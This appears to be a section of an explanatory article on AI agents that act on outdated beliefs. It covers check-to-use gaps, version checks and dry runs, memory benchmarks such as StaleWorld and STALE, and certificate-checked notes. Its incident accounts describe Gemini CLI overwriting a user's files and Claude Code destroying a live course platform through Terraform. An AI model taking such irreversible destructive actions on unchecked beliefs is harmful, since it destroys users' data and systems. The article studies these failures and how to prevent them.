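| Monitoring | A program looks for risky pairs of calls, stops the agent and alerts the user | It caught 25% of the exposed sequences in the benchmark's solutions and 14% in the agent's own |
| Fusing tools | One tool reads and acts in a single step | The average gap in the messaging tasks fell from 1.70 seconds to 0.07 |

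Together, the defences reduced the share of completed runs with a vulnerability from 12% to 8%. The 12% is puzzling because 55 of 66 plans is 83%. A monitor that caught 14% of those would flag about 12% of all runs, so the 12% may include only the cases the monitor detected. If so, the true share after the defences could be much higher than 8%.

Fusing the tool that checks and the tool that acts almost closed the time gap between the two steps, but the model can no longer read the result of the check before the action happens. Fusing therefore works when an ordinary program can test the condition, as in "delete the file if nobody has edited it since 2023", but not when the model has to read the file and judge whether anyone still needs it.

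Web pages need a different check. The defence in *Atomicity for Agents* compares the page just before each action with the page the model saw when it planned its actions. It compares the text, the underlying structure, and the position and appearance of each element, so it can catch a price that has changed beside an unchanged "buy" button, or a button that has moved. If the change is relevant, the program pauses and tells the user. Advertisements and counters change constantly on a busy page, so how useful the defence is there depends on which changes it counts as relevant. Few researchers have worked on the problem. A July 2026 survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, listed only two papers on the check-to-use gap.

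### Version checks and dry runs

Long before language models, programmers had to deal with files changing between the time a program read them and the time it acted on them. A common solution is to give each file or database entry a version number that goes up with every change. Suppose an agent reads `survey.csv` at 10:00 and sees version 7. A colleague's corrections at 10:02 create version 8. At 10:05 the agent sends the request "delete `survey.csv` if it is still version 7". The storage system compares the numbers, refuses the request, and returns an error.

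The storage system compares the versions and deletes the file in one indivisible step, so the file cannot change in between. The agent does not have to guess how quickly the file might change, and the check adds almost no overhead. Many databases and web services accept such conditions, but ordinary commands such as `rm` do not, so developers have to build them into the agent's tools. If the request returns an error, the agent also has to look at the file again before deciding whether to delete it. If it only fetches the new version number and repeats the request, it could delete changes it has not seen.

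A version check protects only the items listed in the request. Because `rates.dat` has had the same version for years, the check passes, the file disappears, and the payroll program fails at the end of the month.

A dry run lists what a command would do without doing it. This is most useful when a command affects more than its wording suggests, such as a deletion that covers every file matching a pattern, because the user or agent can read the list and stop. But the list includes only the effects that the command is built to report. A dry run of the deletion would list `rates.dat` but not any effect on payroll. The list can also go out of date before the real run, unless the system checks that nothing has changed.

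### Choosing what to check

An agent cannot recheck everything before every action. Song and Cai (2026), in *Ask the World Before Acting*, developed a method called EnvProbe that chooses which belief to check next. Before each action, it gives every recorded belief a score:

> priority = importance to the task + relevance to the next action + time since the last check + the model's own uncertainty

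Each part lies between 0 and 1, and the third rises by 0.1 with each step, up to 1. If the highest score passes a threshold and the agent has checks left in its budget, it looks up the true value, corrects its record and plans again. Each check takes the place of one action.

Suppose the disk agent is about to delete `survey.csv`, which it last checked five steps ago. The belief that nobody has edited the file might score 0.5 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 2.1. Before the agent deletes `rates.dat`, the belief that the payroll program runs might score only 0 + 0 + 1 + 0.1 = 1.1, because nothing in the agent's description of the task connects the program to the file. If the agent did check the program before deleting the file, it would find the program running.

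Song and Cai tested the method with GPT-4o mini in three small simulated worlds. In one, the agent used tools that depended on one another, and most changes followed from its own actions. In the other two, objects and routes could change by themselves. They compared EnvProbe with an agent that made its checks at regular intervals:

| Kind of world | Beliefs correct at the end, regular checks | Beliefs correct at the end, EnvProbe |
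|---|---|---|
| Tools | 31.3% | 43.1% |
| Objects and routes | 30.3% | 34.1% |

The method helped, but most beliefs were still wrong, even though every check in these worlds returned the true value. It helped least with changes that came from outside, which are the ones an agent most needs to check for.

In another comparison in the same paper, an agent that never checked anything scored 38.7% in the object and route worlds, better than EnvProbe's 34.1%. This conflicts with Song and Cai's general conclusion that checking substantially improves accuracy. The same table lists two different scores, 35.2% and 30.3%, for a method that relies on the model's uncertainty, so the figures may contain an error. The result for tools looks more reliable than the result for objects and routes.

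More accurate beliefs did not always lead to more completed tasks. When Song and Cai removed the model's own uncertainty from the score, accuracy in the tool world rose from 43.1% to 48.8%, but the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 20.5% to 8.2%. They attribute the drop to the steps the agent used for checking.

They also showed why an agent should not rely on its uncertainty alone to decide what to check. If 100 of its beliefs are wrong and it is confident about 60 of them, it can correct at most 40 by checking only the beliefs it doubts. An agent is especially likely to be confident about stale beliefs, since the 10:00 listing looks as reliable at 10:05 as it did when it arrived.

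### Beliefs as probabilities

Chattopadhayay and Halder's Belief-State Engine takes the log away from the language model altogether. A separate program keeps a probability for every possible state of the world and shows the model only those probabilities. After each action, it updates them in two steps:

> prediction: new chance of state s′ = the sum, over every state s, of (chance of s) × (chance that the action turns s into s′)
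>
> correction: multiply each new chance by the probability of the latest observation in that state, then rescale so that the chances add up to 1

The prediction step contains the persistence assumption. If the program's world model gives every state a 100% chance of staying the same, the step changes nothing and the agent assumes full persistence. A different model can make the agent less sure over time that a state still holds. Suppose files on the shared computer change at the rate used earlier, 0.05 per hour. Eight hours after a listing, the chance that `survey.csv` has not changed is 67%. The agent then sees that the colleague is logged in. If this is 80% likely when the file has changed and 20% likely when it has not, the correction step lowers the chance that the file is unchanged to 34%.

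Chattopadhayay and Halder tested the engine on a standard puzzle in which a tiger is behind one of two doors. Opening the safe door earns 10 points and opening the other loses 100. Listening loses 1 point and indicates the correct side 85% of the time. After one sound, opening the door that seems safer has an expected value of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. If a second sound agrees with the first, the chance of being right rises to about 97% and the expected value to +6.7.

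| What GPT-4o received | Correct door, out of 40 | Average score | Average times it chose to listen |
|---|---|---|---|
| The latest observation | 32 | −12.00 | 0 |
| Its own summary of its beliefs, in words | 32 | −12.00 | 0 |
| Probabilities from the engine | 38 | 3.06 | 1.45 |

With the engine, the model usually listened again before opening a door, and it used almost three times as much text per trial as it did with the latest observation alone. In a repeat of the same set-up, the model got 21 of 25 trials right (84%), so the size of the improvement is uncertain. In a larger task, with 64 possible states of a simulated computer network, the three methods' average scores were too close to tell apart.

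Because of the cost, Chattopadhayay and Halder compared the engine with only two of the six other methods they had planned to test. They left out ReAct, so the experiment does not show that the engine beats the ordinary loop with its growing log.

The tests also involved no outside changes. The tiger stays where it is until the agent opens a door, and the simulated network never changes at all. When Chattopadhayay and Halder removed the prediction step, the results barely changed, because that step had almost nothing to predict. The engine handled uncertainty about a static world, but nobody has yet shown that it helps a language model in a changing one.

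Scale is another obstacle, because a hundred files that may or may not exist have more than 10³⁰ possible states, so a real disk would need approximations. Someone also has to supply the probability that each action changes each state. If that person does not know that the payroll program needs `rates.dat`, the engine will wrongly predict that the program still runs without the file, even if its calculation is exact.

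### The folder that Gemini did not create

Anuraag Gupta lost files while using Google's Gemini CLI in July 2025. The trouble began when a command to create a folder failed. According to Slashdot, when Gupta could not find the folder, the agent searched several times before reporting that the files were gone.

Readers quoted the agent's admission in *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*, a discussion Gupta started under the username anuraag2601. The agent wrote that the command to create the folder had "likely failed silently", and that it had then "misinterpreted" the moves as successful and sent the files to "an unknown location". It added that security restrictions kept it from searching outside the project folder.

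The agent wrote "likely" because it had no record of why the command failed and was inferring the cause from its log, as a reader would. Its account also differs from Gupta's on what happened next. Gupta concluded that the files had overwritten one another, so there was no unknown location to search. Both accounts start with a failed effect, and the overwriting was an omitted effect.

The damage also depended on several other failures. The failure to create the folder apparently produced no clear error. Because Windows treated each move as a rename, the moves may well have reported success, in which case reading their output more carefully would not have helped. The tool also let one file replace another without requiring confirmation. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* records that attempts to undo the damage failed.

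Listing the destination before the first move would have revealed that the folder was missing. Even if the agent hadn't noticed the problem, a move command that refused to overwrite files would have limited the damage to one misnamed file.

### The wrong record file

In 2026, Grigorev lost a course platform while using Claude Code to run Terraform. This loss also began with missing information, because Terraform did not have its record of what it had built. It therefore began to duplicate a running system, which was a closed-world error. Grigorev noticed the error because Terraform first listed what it was about to create, as a dry run does.

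The second error came during the cleanup, when the agent unpacked an archive and so replaced the current record with an older one. The older record was accurate about the live system, but the replacement changed what the next command, "destroy everything in the record", would do. A moment earlier the command would have removed the duplicates, and now it covered the course platform. If the agent still expected only the duplicates to go, it had a stale belief about the record file, caused by an omitted effect of its own unpacking.

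That explanation is inferred from the agent's actions, since Grigorev's account cannot show what the agent predicted. The data was also lost because the agent had permission to destroy the live system and because the automatic snapshots disappeared with the database. Fortune (2026) notes that users can set Claude Code to ask before taking certain actions, but that some programmers let it run more freely to save time. Grigorev told Fortune he hoped others would learn from his mistakes and add safeguards.

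A request for permission would have helped only if it had described the command accurately. "Remove the duplicate infrastructure" sounds harmless, and someone who shared the agent's false belief would have agreed to it. A dry run would have listed the course platform's database by name, because the database was in the restored record, but someone would still have had to read the list.

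## Agents that remember between sessions, 2023–2026

An agent's log normally disappears when its session ends. Many agents now save notes and load the relevant ones in later sessions to avoid solving the same problem twice. These notes can be months old when the agent reads them, whereas a log may be only a few minutes out of date.

### How an agent finds an old note

A language model usually writes the note, which might contain a fact about the user or the steps that completed a task. A second model turns the note into a list of several hundred numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When a new request arrives, the program converts it in the same way and compares it with every note:

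> similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here, a is the list for the request and b is the list for a note. The result is 1 when the two lists point in exactly the same direction. The program adds the best-matching notes, often the top five, to the prompt.

Both lists depend only on the texts, so if the world changes and the texts do not, every score stays the same. A high score means that a note is about the right subject, but does not indicate whether the note is still true.

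*When Nothing Announces the Change* (Ren and Zhang, 2026) describes an assistant asked to repay a friend for dinner, using a phone number the user supplies. In the first session, the agent looks up the number in the contacts, finds the friend's account on the payment service Venmo, sends the money and saves the account in its notes. Before the fourth session, the number passes to a different contact without the agent being notified. When the user repeats the request, it still matches the old note, so the agent skips the lookup and pays the wrong person.

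### When somebody states the change

Studies of outdated memory differ in how much the agent learns about the change. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tests a case where the memory receives written statements of both the old fact and the new one. It uses 892 real-world facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team a cyclist rides for. A question about which team Peter Sagan rides for now matches both statements about equally well, because both name him. On the 468 facts that Murshed held out for testing, the top retrieved statement was out of date 53% of the time.

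Sorting the two best matches by date put the current statement first for 92.5% of questions but left the old one in the list. When Qwen2.5 14B, a small language model, answered from the top five results, sorting lowered its accuracy from 55.8% to 32.9%. GLM-4.6 improved slightly with sorting. Showing the year of each statement raised both models' accuracy to about 95%, with or without sorting. Showing dates therefore solves most of this problem, as long as the dates are correct and the newer statement is in memory.

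Murshed also tested memory software that developers already use. One system, Graphiti, marked 157 of 179 replaced facts as outdated, but its default search did not use the marks. The search's top result was current for 34.7% of questions by default, and for 83.3% when Murshed made the search use them.

*Supersede* (Patel, 2026) had agents read a conversation one session at a time and rewrite up to 300 characters of notes after each. The agents then answered a question about something the user had updated. GPT-5.4 answered 92% of 78 questions correctly with the whole conversation in its prompt and 77% from its notes. In a smaller test with GPT-4.1 mini, accuracy fell from 68% to 28% when the conversation grew from about 2 sessions to 48, and notes 24 times as long did not help. Training a small model on the task raised its score from 7 correct answers to 13 in a single run.

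Some of these errors come from forgetting rather than stale beliefs. When Patel's test asked where Rachel had moved, GPT-5.4 replied that it had no information about Rachel. The test had no matching questions about facts that stayed the same, so it cannot show how much of the 15-point drop the updates caused.

WK-Drift, another benchmark from 2026, gives the agent a structured description of each change. According to Ren and Zhang, agents with outdated procedures in memory could still do worse than agents with no memory.

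### When a remark only implies the change

People often mention a change without spelling out its consequences. In an example from *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a user tells an assistant about cycling to work every day, and months later asks how to recover from a broken leg. The user never says that the cycling has stopped. An assistant that suggests a cycling route has missed an indirect effect of the injury, like a planner that moves a wagon without accounting for the bomb on it.

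The benchmark has 400 such scenarios. In half of them, the later remark implies a new value for the same fact, as when a user who lived in Seattle sets up utilities in Portland. In the other half, it concerns a different fact on which the old one depends. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55.2% right overall:

| What the user asks | Same fact | Dependent fact |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the old fact is still true | 92% | 69% |
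| For help that assumes the old fact, such as a maintenance plan for a daily cyclist | 30% | 14% |
| For ordinary help, such as a commuting plan | 71% | 55% |

The middle row suggests that a user who shares the agent's stale belief is a poor safeguard. Gemini could usually identify an outdated fact when asked about it directly, but mostly went along with requests that assumed the fact was still true. Some of the scenarios are debatable, though. In one, the model is supposed to infer from a bark scorpion in a user's boot that the user has left Portland.

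LightMem, the best of the five existing memory systems tested, retrieved the new remark for 77.5% of the questions in the first two rows. Even with the remark retrieved, it failed 56% of the direct questions and 99% of those that assumed the old fact. When a new remark arrived, LightMem often found the old note it contradicted, but flagged only 3.3% of these notes for an update.

Chao and colleagues built CUPMem, which responds to a new remark by searching for stored facts that the remark might affect, including facts on related subjects, and marking the ones that no longer hold. With GPT-4o mini, it scored 68.0%, compared with 8.7% for the same model reading the conversation without CUPMem. On ordinary requests for help it scored only 32% and 43%, so an accurate memory did not always lead to suitable advice.

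### When nothing reports the change

CUPMem starts its search only after a new remark, and the payment example has none. Ren and Zhang built the StaleWorld benchmark for this situation. It has 787 tasks in a simulator of everyday apps, including Venmo, Gmail and Spotify. Some tasks require an answer, such as the user's most-played song, and most of the others require an action, such as a payment.

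An agent attempts each task in six sessions in each of two copies of the simulated world. The database stays the same in one copy, but in the other it changes before the fourth session, which alters the correct answer or the correct target of the action. The instructions are the same in both copies, and nothing mentions the change. The main experiments used the model Qwen3.8 27B.

With ordinary retrieval memory, the agent had these success rates on the 700 tasks in the main comparison:

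| Database | Sessions 1–3 | Sessions 4–6 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes before session 4 | 0.784 | 0.184 | −0.600 |
| Stays the same | 0.786 | 0.834 | +0.048 |

In sessions 4 to 6, success was therefore 0.834 where nothing had changed and 0.184 where something had. To measure the harm from the change, Ren and Zhang subtracted the second difference from the first:

> difference-in-differences = −0.600 − 0.048 = −0.648

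The subtraction corrects for improvement from practice. In the unchanged copy, the agent's memory helped it improve by 4.8 points, and it would presumably have improved about as much in the other copy if that had also stayed the same. For an agent without memory, the result was only −0.028, so the changed tasks were hardly more difficult. Patel's study had no such comparison.

On tasks that asked for an answer, the retrieval agent repeated its old answer in all 1,260 sessions where it had solved the task before the change. It could do so because it retrieved its notes reliably. In a separate test that reworded the requests and stored notes from 56 tasks in one memory, the agent found the right note about 96% of the time. It succeeded in 92% of the later sessions in unchanged worlds and 26% in changed ones.

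### Answering from a stale note and acting on one

A wrong answer can be harmless because the person who receives it may check it before using it. But when an agent sends money based on a wrong belief, no one sees the result until after the payment, which the agent often cannot reverse.

StaleWorld has 283 tasks that consist only of actions Ren and Zhang call irreversible. In the 849 sessions after the change, the retrieval agent acted on the wrong target 143 times, for instance by paying or texting the wrong person. An agent without memory did so once, and neither agent did before the change. The simulator resets itself after every session, but nobody could reset a real bank account that way.

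After the change, the retrieval agent completed 43.3% of the action tasks and the agent without memory completed 37.1%, because the notes still helped with the parts that had not changed. A benchmark that counted only completed tasks would therefore have missed the problem. The agent without memory mostly failed by running out of steps, which wastes time but does not send money to the wrong recipient.

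### Notes that carry their own checks

Ren and Zhang's remedy is to store each note with a certificate, a list of database queries and the results they gave when the agent wrote the note. Before using the note, a program runs the queries again:

> use the note only if every query gives the same result as before

In the payment example, one query would look up which contact has the phone number and that contact's Venmo account. If the result differs, the agent ignores the note and solves the task again. If the result is the same, the agent knows whom to pay but still has to send the money. The queries only read data and do not use a language model.

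STRIPS also rechecked what a derived fact depended on before using it, but only against its own model. A certificate check queries the live database, so it can detect outside changes.

These are the results for sessions 4 to 6. The cost counts one point for each query to an app, five for each call to the language model and one for each thousand tokens, the fragments of text that the model processes:

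| Agent | Success, database unchanged | Success, database changed | Cost per success, database changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 72.4% | 68.9% | 219 |
| Retrieval memory | 83.4% | 18.4% | 379 |
| Memory with certificates | 80.7% | 70.6% | 163 |

With certificates, the agent kept most of the benefit of memory when nothing changed and did slightly better than an agent without memory when something did. It acted on the wrong target once, and it rejected all 537 outdated certificates in the first session after the change.

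That perfect record is weak evidence of how the method handles changes that the designers did not foresee. Ren and Zhang wrote both the changes and the certificates for each type of task, and they confirmed before the experiment that every certificate would reject its changed world. In a harder test, a language model wrote the certificates for 87 unfamiliar tasks. Its certificates missed three outdated notes because the model had left out a fact that each note depended on. Success after the change was 55.9%, about the same as without memory, at a lower cost.

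Certificates can therefore omit relevant conditions, just as action models can. Suppose the disk agent has a note that `rates.dat` is safe to delete, with a certificate that nobody has opened the file since 2023. The certificate passes because nothing has changed, but the note was wrong from the start, and the certificate includes no query to check which programs link to the file.

### What a shorter check can miss

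An exact certificate covers everything that could change the answer. For a fact from a document, it can contain a hash of the full text, which will almost certainly change if anyone edits a single character. For the most-played song in a large library, it would have to cover the play count of every song.

Ren and Zhang mostly used a limited certificate for such rankings, which stores the list of songs and the play counts of the top three. Suppose those counts are 50, 48 and 45, and the song in fortieth place rises from 10 plays to 60. That song is now the most played, but the list and the three stored counts haven't changed, so the certificate passes and the agent names the wrong song.

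In a test of this weakness, a low-ranked item jumped to the top in each of 18 tasks. The limited certificates missed all 18 changes, while certificates that scanned the remaining items caught them all. A scan took about 28 queries on average, compared with 9 for the limited check.

A limited certificate can also fail when the answer is still correct. If the user plays the top song again, its play count no longer matches the stored value, even though it is still the top song. Ren and Zhang found no false alarms in 3,271 checks after irrelevant changes, but those changes affected records the certificates did not cover.

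### Trusting, checking or solving again

An agent with an old note has three choices, with these expected costs:

> trust the note = cost of reuse + chance it is stale × loss from a wrong result
>
> check it = cost of the check + chance it passes × cost of reuse + chance it fails × cost of solving
>
> solve again = cost of solving

Suppose solving a task takes 100 units of effort, reusing a saved answer takes 5, checking whether it is still valid takes 8, and one note in ten is stale. An agent that checks first, and solves the task again only when the note is stale, uses 8 + (0.9 × 5) + (0.1 × 100) = 22.5 units on average, far less than solving it again every time. An agent that trusts every note uses 5 units plus a tenth of the loss from acting on a stale one, so checking is better if that loss exceeds 175 units. The loss from sending a payment to a stranger probably exceeds that, while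 the loss from an outdated song title may not. If an answer depends on a great many records, checking them all can take as much effort as solving the task, and the agent may as well solve it.

A cheaper alternative is to let notes expire, as the softbot's designers did in the 1990s. Microsoft (2026) offers a time-to-live setting for the memory of agents on its Foundry service. Ren and Zhang compared expiry with certificates on 49 tasks, each repeated over ten sessions, with relevant and irrelevant changes at irregular times:

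| Method | Success after relevant changes | Cost per success, all sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Notes never expire | 12.0% | 88 |
| Notes expire after two sessions | 69.6% | 113 |
| Notes expire after three sessions | 70.1% | 99 |
| Notes expire after four sessions | 65.8% | 91 |
| Certificates, with repair | 89.1% | 59 |

Short expiry times made the agent discard many good notes and solve those tasks again, but it still used some stale notes when facts changed soon after it wrote them. The comparison is somewhat biased towards certificates, because the version that used them had two other advantages. When a check failed, the model received the fact that had changed, and when a check passed on an action task, the agent could rerun the earlier program without calling the model. Neither feature requires giving up expiry times, and the experiment does not show how much each contributed.

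The company that runs a service could also report changes to the agent. *Invalidation Contracts for Cross-Episode Agent Memory* (2026) proposes that servers attach a version stamp to their responses, with a hint about whether the agent may store what it has learned. Agents that contact the server before relying on their notes would then be notified of changes that would otherwise go unannounced.

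### How far the StaleWorld results go

In StaleWorld's main test, every change affected the fact the task depended on. The fall from 0.834 to 0.184 therefore measures the effect of a stale note, not how often notes go stale in ordinary use. The apps are simulations in which nobody else edits the data during a session, so the tests don't cover changes between the check and the payment. Both models came from the Qwen family. Ren and Zhang built their own simplified versions of the rival memory methods, and no other group has repeated the experiment.

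A different group, Wu, Ding and Huang (2026), found a similar collapse in another simulated world. In *ERRAND*, they gave an agent 26 notes about matters such as which paths were open, all true at the start, and then changed the world without telling the agent. On steps that used a note, the agent succeeded 85.8% of the time while the note was true and 6.3% once it was false.

In this world, each check used up a step that the agent could have spent on its task. Wu and colleagues valued a check as follows, where q is the chance that a note is stale, ℓ is the loss from using a stale note and g is the gain from using a good one:

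> value of a check = the smaller of q × ℓ and (1 − q) × g

With ℓ at 10 and g at 5, a check is worth 1 when q is 0.1, about 3.3 when q is one third, and 0.5 when q is 0.9. A note that is almost certainly stale is not worth checking, because the agent can stop using it. The full method also accounts for how often the agent needs the note, and it uses the results when ordinary work tests a note without a separate check.

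With no limit on checks, this agent spent 11% of its steps on them. An agent that immediately checked every doubtful note spent 71%, and still did 4.5 points worse than Wu and colleagues' method did with a limit.

### When actions stop working as they used to

The beliefs in StaleWorld concern facts that an agent can look up with a query, such as who has a phone number. Agents also remember how the environment responds to their actions. *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) keeps the two kinds of belief in separate records. One record describes the present situation and starts afresh in each session. The other contains rules about what actions do and carries over to later sessions.

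In one example, an agent has to make compound X. It believes that X is stable up to 120 °C, but heats a sample to 100 °C and finds that it has decomposed. A note to "use a lower temperature" would help only with making X, whereas a rule that X decomposes above a certain temperature would also help the agent store, ship and analyse it.

Each rule states that an action has a certain result under some condition. The agent may rely on a new rule only after it has held in separate sessions and tests, and the surprise that suggested the rule does not count as support. If a counterexample appears later, the agent can narrow the rule to the cases where it still works or suspend it. If repeated counterexamples leave the rule with no support, the agent retires it.

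Such rules can also become outdated. A note that Railway's API carries out deletions immediately would have been true when PocketOS lost its storage volume, but it would be false now because Railway has added a 48-hour delay. Classical planning let fluents change over time but kept action models fixed.

A real software update can have the same effect. *SKILL.nb* (2026) tested agents on 180 tasks in GitLab, a service for storing and managing code. On later versions of GitLab, agents that used memories from version 15 did worse than agents that started with none, because the pages and steps had changed.

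Wang and colleagues report that their agent revised outdated rules and recovered after unannounced changes in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds. On ALFWorld, a simulated household, GPT-5.4 succeeded on 76.1% of tasks with the learned rules and 44.8% without them. Because the household's rules never change, this result shows that the agent can learn rules but doesn't show whether it notices when they become outdated.

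Changes to rules are harder for an agent to notice than changes to facts, because a read-only query may not reveal what an action now does. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), the functions behind the tools' names change, and an agent has to call a changed tool to find out. Memory reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's total actions from 155 to 140, but reduced its first encounters with changed tools only from 20 to 19. In a test world, these encounters added only a few steps. If Railway removed its 48-hour delay again, an agent that relied on the delay might discover the change only by deleting something permanently.
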